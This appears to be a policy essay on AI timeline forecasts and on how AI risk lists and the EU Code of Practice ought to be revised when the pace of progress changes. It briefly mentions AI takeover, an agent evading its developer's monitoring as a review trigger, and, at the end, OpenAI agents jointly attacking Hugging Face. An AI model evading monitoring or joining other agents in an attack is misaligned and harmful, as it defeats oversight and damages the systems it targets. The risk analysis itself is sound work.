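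Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, the median date for the superhuman researcher became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

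The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use METR's assessment or Anthropic's reports about its own staff and systems. A model that gives an observed result less than a 4 percent chance may also be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

Their forecast also assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute dates don't have this condition, so they already include each forecaster's estimate of the chance of a slowdown. To compare them, a reader has to add the slowdown case to the first forecast. If "probably" means 70 percent, and there is a 20 percent chance of a deliberate slowdown that would cut the probability to 10 percent, the overall probability is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 10, or 58 percent. The 70 percent should already allow for a shortage of money,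 because that would not be a deliberate slowdown.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Recent forecasts of AI test results have mostly underestimated progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The experts gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3 percent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

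The institute's 2026 panel made a similar mistake. When its survey began, the best 80 percent time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That forecast implied a doubling time of about seven months, which matches the older trend. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The panel expected even slower growth after that. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Growing from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings, so the forecast implies that the horizon doubles about every 20 months. The superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028.

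Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, grades the predictions he made as a member of that panel. In 2025 he expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 94 percent in September 2026. He also cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, but mathematicians have not yet fully verified the proof.

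Other forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had moved at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and a preliminary update in July raised this to 75 percent. Todd also found that AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, while most forecasters were right to expect little effect on overall employment and economic growth so far.

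The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the project shortened its forecasts slightly, and three months later it made its much larger change. Anyone who quotes a forecast that changes this often should include its date.

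The forecasting errors show that many forecasters gave too little weight to the faster trend that began in 2024, but they don't show how long that trend will last. They are therefore not a reason to always expect faster progress. Many of the misses concern mathematics and programming, where AI has improved fastest, and nearly all come from the same two years. Todd says his early forecasts were often halfway between the older trend and the faster one because he did not know which would continue. Someone who gives equal weight to two trajectories will look wrong whichever one happens, even if the weights were reasonable.

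### Could the yearly chance fall after 2030?

*Transformative AI* means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The chance of it arriving in any given year could peak before about 2030 and then fall. Developers have been increasing compute several-fold a year, but they cannot keep multiplying their spending indefinitely. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect both training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, which would slow progress unless automated AI research makes up for it.

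Suppose each doubling of effective compute has a 2 percent chance of producing transformative AI if earlier doublings have not. Suppose also that training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve 24-fold a year, the rate Whitfill and colleagues' theory requires to explain the pace of 2026. Effective compute then doubles 6.6 times a year. The table shows what happens if the growth of compute then halves.

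| | Doublings of effective compute a year | Yearly chance of transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of 2026 | 6.6 | 12.5 percent |
| Compute growth halves and algorithmic progress slows with it | 3.3 | 6.4 percent |
| Compute growth halves and algorithms improve as fast as before | 5.6 | 10.7 percent |

The 2 percent figure is invented, but the comparison shows why the source of algorithmic progress matters. The yearly chance falls by about half if better algorithms depend on large experiments, but hardly at all if they depend mostly on researchers' ideas. In the second case, it could even rise if AI does a growing share of the research.

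In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander expects a worldwide compute bottleneck around 2028 and thinks it could hold AI back more than expected if algorithms depend heavily on compute. But he says nobody knows how quickly AI can improve itself when there is far more research talent than compute.

Progress could also disappoint because developers' methods cannot produce transformative AI, regardless of compute. If developers go through many doublings by 2030 without reaching it, that is some evidence of such a limit, and the chance of reaching it with each later doubling should be put below 2 percent.

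Published forecasts do not clearly show a fall in the yearly chance that highly capable AI arrives. Alexander puts the probability of AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs at 25 percent by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. These figures imply a nearly constant hazard rate, which is the chance that such AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived already. The rate is 5.6 percent a year between 2027 and 2034 and 6.1 percent a year between 2034 and 2045. The probability added each year drops from 3.6 percentage points to 2.3 because there are fewer remaining futures in which such AI has not yet arrived.

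Estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply an annual hazard rate that rises from about 1.7 percent before 2039 to 2.6 percent between 2039 and 2050. Because these are averages over a decade or more, they could hide a peak around 2030. To show such a peak, a survey would need experts to estimate the probability for each of the next several years, and then again assuming that compute growth slows.

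## How should a list of AI risks be revised when the trajectory changes?

Forecasts of AI progress can change within months, and each change can leave a list of AI risks with the wrong priorities. Governments, companies and auditors use such lists to decide which dangers to test for and where to spend money. The leading lists sort risks by cause, type of harm or how a catastrophe would unfold. None sorts them by how much they depend on the pace of progress, although the EU's Code of Practice comes close.

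### How the leading lists sort risks

The largest collection of AI risks is MIT's *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which compiles risks from other people's lists. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Its causal taxonomy records whether people or AI systems cause each risk, whether they do so intentionally, and whether the risk arises before or after a model is deployed. Its domain taxonomy sorts the risks into seven areas, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains.

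The "timing" category in the causal taxonomy records whether a risk arises before or after deployment, so it can't be used to tell whether a slowdown would postpone the risk. It can be used to identify which risks remain if companies slow down only their public releases, since those are the ones that arise before deployment. Only 13 percent of the classified risks arise before deployment, compared with 62 percent after, so existing lists give little attention to the stage at which an intelligence explosion would begin.

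The pace of AI development appears in two of the 24 subdomains. "Governance failure" includes rules that fall behind AI development, and "competitive dynamics" covers races that lead developers to release unsafe systems. This treats pace as a separate risk, but it also affects the size of many of the other risks.

Other lists have similar gaps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A 2023 scheme traces catastrophes to malicious use, AI races, careless organisations and rogue AI systems, but does not show which dangers would recede if the race slowed. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes a framework by Chin that rates six risks on seven attributes. These include intent and reach but not pace, though Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks.

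*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

A slowdown would help with accumulative risks as well as decisive ones, as Kasirzadeh's example shows. In her scenario for 2040, manipulation, hacking, surveillance and unemployment reinforce one another. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies adopted AI too quickly for workers to retrain. Slower adoption would have made that collapse less likely. The accumulative path in her diagram zigzags because society partly recovers between disruptions, and a slower pace might leave more time for recovery.

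### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Its safety chapter, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires developers that sign it to assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
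- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Developers also have to look for other systemic risks, and the Code lists six characteristics that can contribute to one. Two of these resemble the kinds of dependence described at the start. "Capability-dependent" risks grow with what models can do, and "reach-dependent" risks grow with how widely people use them. "High velocity" refers to how fast the harm can unfold. This differs from pace-dependence, since a computer worm could spread within hours even if AI had not improved for years.

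The Code comes closest to recording the pace of progress in its rules on forecasting. A developer divides each risk into tiers, defined mainly by model capabilities, and estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier it has already reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions. If progress slowed, the estimated dates would become later, and regulators would have a record of which risks had been postponed. However, the estimates cover only the developer's own models, and the public may see only a summary.

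### Priorities that assume an unstated pace

Even a list that ranks risks by severity can be hard to revise after a slowdown. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts estimated how much harm each of the repository's 24 risks would do by 2030, and could revise their answers after seeing other people's. Harm counted as catastrophic if it meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

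| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5 percent | 12 percent |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0 percent | 12 percent |
| Power centralisation | 18.0 percent | 11 percent |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6 percent | 7 percent |

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, ranks risks using expert estimates under two scenarios. The scenarios differ in what governments and companies do about the risks, and neither specifies how fast AI improves. The paper presents the results as estimates "under current trajectories", but each expert had to decide what the current trajectory was. We therefore cannot tell how the ranking would change if progress slowed.

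Saeri and colleagues suggest repeating such surveys as AI capabilities change. Asking about each risk at two speeds of progress would also help, although it would lengthen an already long survey. Experts rated the severity of risks only in their own areas, so each risk received between 34 and 163 answers. The probabilities may be too high, because people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

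### A proposed entry for each risk

Slattery and colleagues found that few taxonomies explain how their makers will revise them. The procedure below is a proposal, and it is untested. It starts with five pieces of information about each risk:

1. the capability the risk needs, and whether any model has reached it
2. its kind or kinds of dependence on progress
3. the main evidence, with its date
4. how fast defences are improving, and how long the slowest important one takes to put in place
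5. an observation that would trigger a review

Each entry should describe one mechanism. The repository's subdomain for weapons and cyberattacks covers both states that build autonomous weapons and individuals who misuse ordinary AI tools. A slowdown would affect these two risks very differently, so they need separate entries.

The trigger for starting work on a defence should leave enough time to finish it. Suppose a defence takes a year to set up and the best models gain 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Work then has to begin while they are still 15 points below the dangerous level. At half the pace, 7.5 points would be enough. But progress could speed up again, so it is safer to keep the 15-point trigger. If the slow pace lasted, the defence would be ready a year early.

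The table gives short entries for six risks, using the evidence available in late 2026. The triggers are suggestions.

| Risk | Capability needed | Dependence | Defences | Trigger for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | AI that does most AI research; not reached | Feedback | Outside oversight of developers, still at an early stage | One more index point makes AI research 15 percent more productive |
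| Active loss of control | AI that can defeat human countermeasures; probably not reached | Threshold, partly pace | Control methods, improving at an unknown rate | An agent evades its developer's monitoring for weeks |
| Overwhelmed institutions | No single capability | Pace | New laws and trained staff, which take years | Regulators' backlog of AI problems grows for a year |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Reached | Exposure, partly pace | Software updates, fast at large companies and slow at hospitals | An open-weight model matches a closed one whose hacking abilities are restricted |
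| Novel biological weapons | Not reached in mid-2026, in Anthropic's judgement of its own model | Threshold | DNA screening and stockpiles, which take years | A developer's tests show that a model has crossed the threshold |
| Job losses among young workers | Reached for some tasks | Exposure | Retraining, which takes years | The employment gap in exposed jobs grows from 19 to 25 percent |

The biological trigger in the table comes too late for defences that take years to build, so governments would have to start on them before any model reached that trigger.

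### Revising the list

When the trajectory seems to have changed, whoever maintains the list would take five steps.

1. *Identify the cause.* A saturated test or an unreleased model can make progress look slower than it is. If the slowdown is real, its cause affects what happens to safety budgets, rivals and unused chips.
2. *Re-estimate likelihood and timing separately.* Each entry needs the chance of harm by a near date, the chance by a much later one, and the expected date of any missing capability. If only the first falls much, the risk has been postponed.
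3. *Keep postponed risks on the list.* Each one needs a trigger for restoring its priority. The average list that Slattery and colleagues studied covers only eight of their 24 subdomains, so readers cannot assume that its makers considered a missing risk and judged it small.
4. *Add the risks that the slowdown creates.* Examples are cuts to safety staff and the sale of a bankrupt developer's models.
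5. *Log the reasons.* The log should give the old and new estimates, the evidence, the date and the people who made the decision. The Code of Practice already requires developers to keep a similar changelog when they update their safety frameworks.

The next table applies these steps to two invented cases. In the first, investors withdraw and compute worldwide grows half as fast for three years. In the second, the United States and China agree to stop training frontier models for two years, inspect each other's data centres and move some research compute to safety work. People can keep using existing models in both cases.

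| Risk | Funding-led slowdown | Negotiated pause |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Later, and less likely if research needs large experiments | Later, but still possible if AI can keep doing research on existing chips |
| Active loss of control | Later; more or less likely depending on safety budgets | Later, and less likely if the safety research succeeds |
| Overwhelmed institutions | Less likely; priority falls | Less likely during the pause; priority rises again before it ends |
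| AI-assisted cyberattacks | More likely at first, as existing capabilities spread; priority rises | The same, with more time to repair old software |
| Novel biological weapons | Later; work on slow defences continues | Later, except for small specialised models that the pause does not cover |
| Job losses among young workers | Continue, perhaps faster if developers sell existing models harder | Continue as more employers adopt existing models |
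| New entries | Safety cuts, and sales of models by bankrupt developers | Secret training, and a rapid rebound if the agreement collapses |

A risk can keep its priority even if it becomes less likely by 2030. Novel biological weapons become less likely by that date in both cases, but governments still need years to set up screening of DNA orders and build stockpiles. The slowdown gives them a better chance of finishing in time, which is a reason to keep funding the work. Spending on work that must be repeated for each new model, such as testing, is easier to reduce.

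The same procedure works when progress speeds up. METR's finding in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed would be a reason to bring expected dates forward and start sooner on defences that take a long time to build.

### Where assessors would disagree

Loss of control under a funding-led slowdown is the hardest entry to fill in, because assessors might disagree about whether the risk goes up or down. In the earlier worked example, halving the pace raises the chance of catastrophe from 38 to 48 percent if nobody learns anything, and lowers it to 28 percent if safety research halves the hazard. An assessor would raise the estimate if they expected developers to cut their safety teams, and lower it if they expected safety research to continue.

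The average of 48 and 28 is 38, so a list that recorded only the average would show no change. It is better to record both estimates and the assumption on which the assessors disagree, because later evidence about safety budgets could show which assessor was closer.

The entry for an intelligence explosion has a similar problem, because Whitfill and Wu's data do not show whether scarce compute would prevent one. Assessors who agree about the danger at each pace of progress could also still disagree about how long the slowdown will last.

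Other disagreements concern values. In a survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts' disagreements about who was vulnerable to AI risks were mostly factual, while their disagreements about who was responsible were mostly about what people owe one another. Setting the priority of a postponed risk involves both kinds of question. Two assessors might agree that a danger had moved from 2030 to 2036 and still disagree about how much to spend on it now, because one cares more about people already being harmed by fraud or unemployment. The log should therefore record the estimates separately from the decision about priority.

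### The EU's compute threshold

Some categories become outdated because they rely on a number that made sense at an earlier stage of AI development. For example, the EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of models that exceed a threshold of 10^25 training operations. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice assumed these duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In July 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months.

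The threshold also misses capable models that were trained efficiently. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, the central estimate for the older trend, a developer can match a model that took 10^25 operations with about 2.3 × 10^23 operations three years later, which is one forty-third as much compute and well below the threshold. The law therefore comes to cover many models that are far behind the frontier, while missing others that are as capable as those it originally covered.

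Raising the threshold to 10^26 operations would place extra duties on fewer ordinary models, but developers could then train more capable models without reaching the limit. A threshold on training compute also does not account for any gains from giving a model more compute when people use it.

The AI Act has provisions for both problems. Article 51, as printed on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect changes such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold has equivalent capabilities or impact, according to the text on Prighter. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) cited an internal note in which the Commission prioritized reviewing the threshold that year and gave less priority to the criteria for systemic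 risk. By April, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission had not committed to an update.

The compute threshold would still become outdated if progress slowed. Fewer developers might be able to afford very large training runs, but the compute needed for a given capability would keep falling as long as algorithms improved. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have the same problem because it uses the same threshold.

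A plateau would have a different effect on rules that compare models with one another. According to the drafters, the AI Act's definition of systemic risk centres on capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If the frontier stopped moving, more developers would catch up, and their models would meet that definition. The Code also exempts a model from its security requirements once a more capable open-weight model exists, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one. Open-weight models might overtake some closed models during a plateau, and the Code would then let the owners of those closed models stop protecting them.

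### Company frameworks based on capability levels

Company safety frameworks usually specify stronger safeguards for more capable models. The Code of Practice requires every risk tier to be measurable and at least one to be above the model's current level. Better algorithms make compute thresholds outdated but not these tiers, because the tiers depend on what a model can do rather than how its developer trained it.

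But capability tiers are a poor way to detect risks that grow through use. If ten times as many people used a model, it could do much more harm without moving up a tier. During a plateau, new models might not reach the next tier for years, so the framework would need other reasons for a review. The Code requires a developer to reassess its framework at least every 12 months after releasing a model, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable.

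Definitions of harm can become outdated too. In a test of their survey, Saeri and colleagues set the lower limit for a catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion. They later raised it to $100 billion because some of the risks already caused more than $10 billion in damage a year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion is neither "severe" nor "catastrophic".

A company can also change its promises about what it will do when a model reaches a given level of capability. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Its response to a dangerous capability therefore depends partly on how close its rivals are. Rivals tend to catch up during a plateau, so Anthropic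 might have less reason to pause, even though the same model would be just as dangerous. An entry that relies on a company's promise should include the promise's conditions.

### Would frequent revision become an excuse to ignore risks?

Companies and governments could use revisions to lower the priority of risks that are expensive to address. A developer might cite two disappointing models and claim that loss of control is no longer urgent. Politicians who lost interest during a plateau might accept this claim without much evidence.

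One option is to make a risk's priority harder to lower than to raise. A single credible observation, such as a model passing a dangerous-capability test, could be enough to raise it. To lower it, assessors would need about a year of evidence, because six months of METR's measurements cannot reliably distinguish a four-month doubling time from an eight-month one. Someone with no financial interest in the result should also have to approve the reduction.

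This rule would keep money committed for up to a year to risks that had really receded. It also gives assessors a reason to avoid raising priorities that they would later find hard to lower. The log cannot stop a dishonest revision, but it lets outsiders see what changed and check the stated reasons. Leaving the list alone would not prevent motivated choices, because officials can ignore an entry without deleting it or having to give a reason.

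### Is a stable list more useful than a current one?

Keeping the list stable has advantages. Researchers can compare surveys over time only if the surveys ask about the same risks, and companies need to know which rules will apply to a model they are planning. For this reason, the people who drafted the Code's safety chapter recommended reviewing it at regular intervals, such as every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases.

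At the pace of 2026, AI capabilities can change a lot in the two years between reviews. The time horizon would grow 64-fold over that period if it doubled every four months, and eightfold if it doubled every eight. A fixed review schedule could therefore suit a plateau but be much too slow during rapid progress.

The names and definitions of risks can stay the same while the estimates change. For example, the maintainers could review the categories every two years and the entries every six months, or whenever a trigger occurs. Regulators could then keep legal duties fixed between category reviews but change which risks they investigate first.

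Sometimes the categories need to change before the next scheduled review. Slattery and colleagues found risks from interactions between AI agents in only 7 percent of the lists they reviewed. An organisation without a category for such risks would have had to add one after OpenAI's agents jointly attacked Hugging Face, even if its next review was more than a year away.
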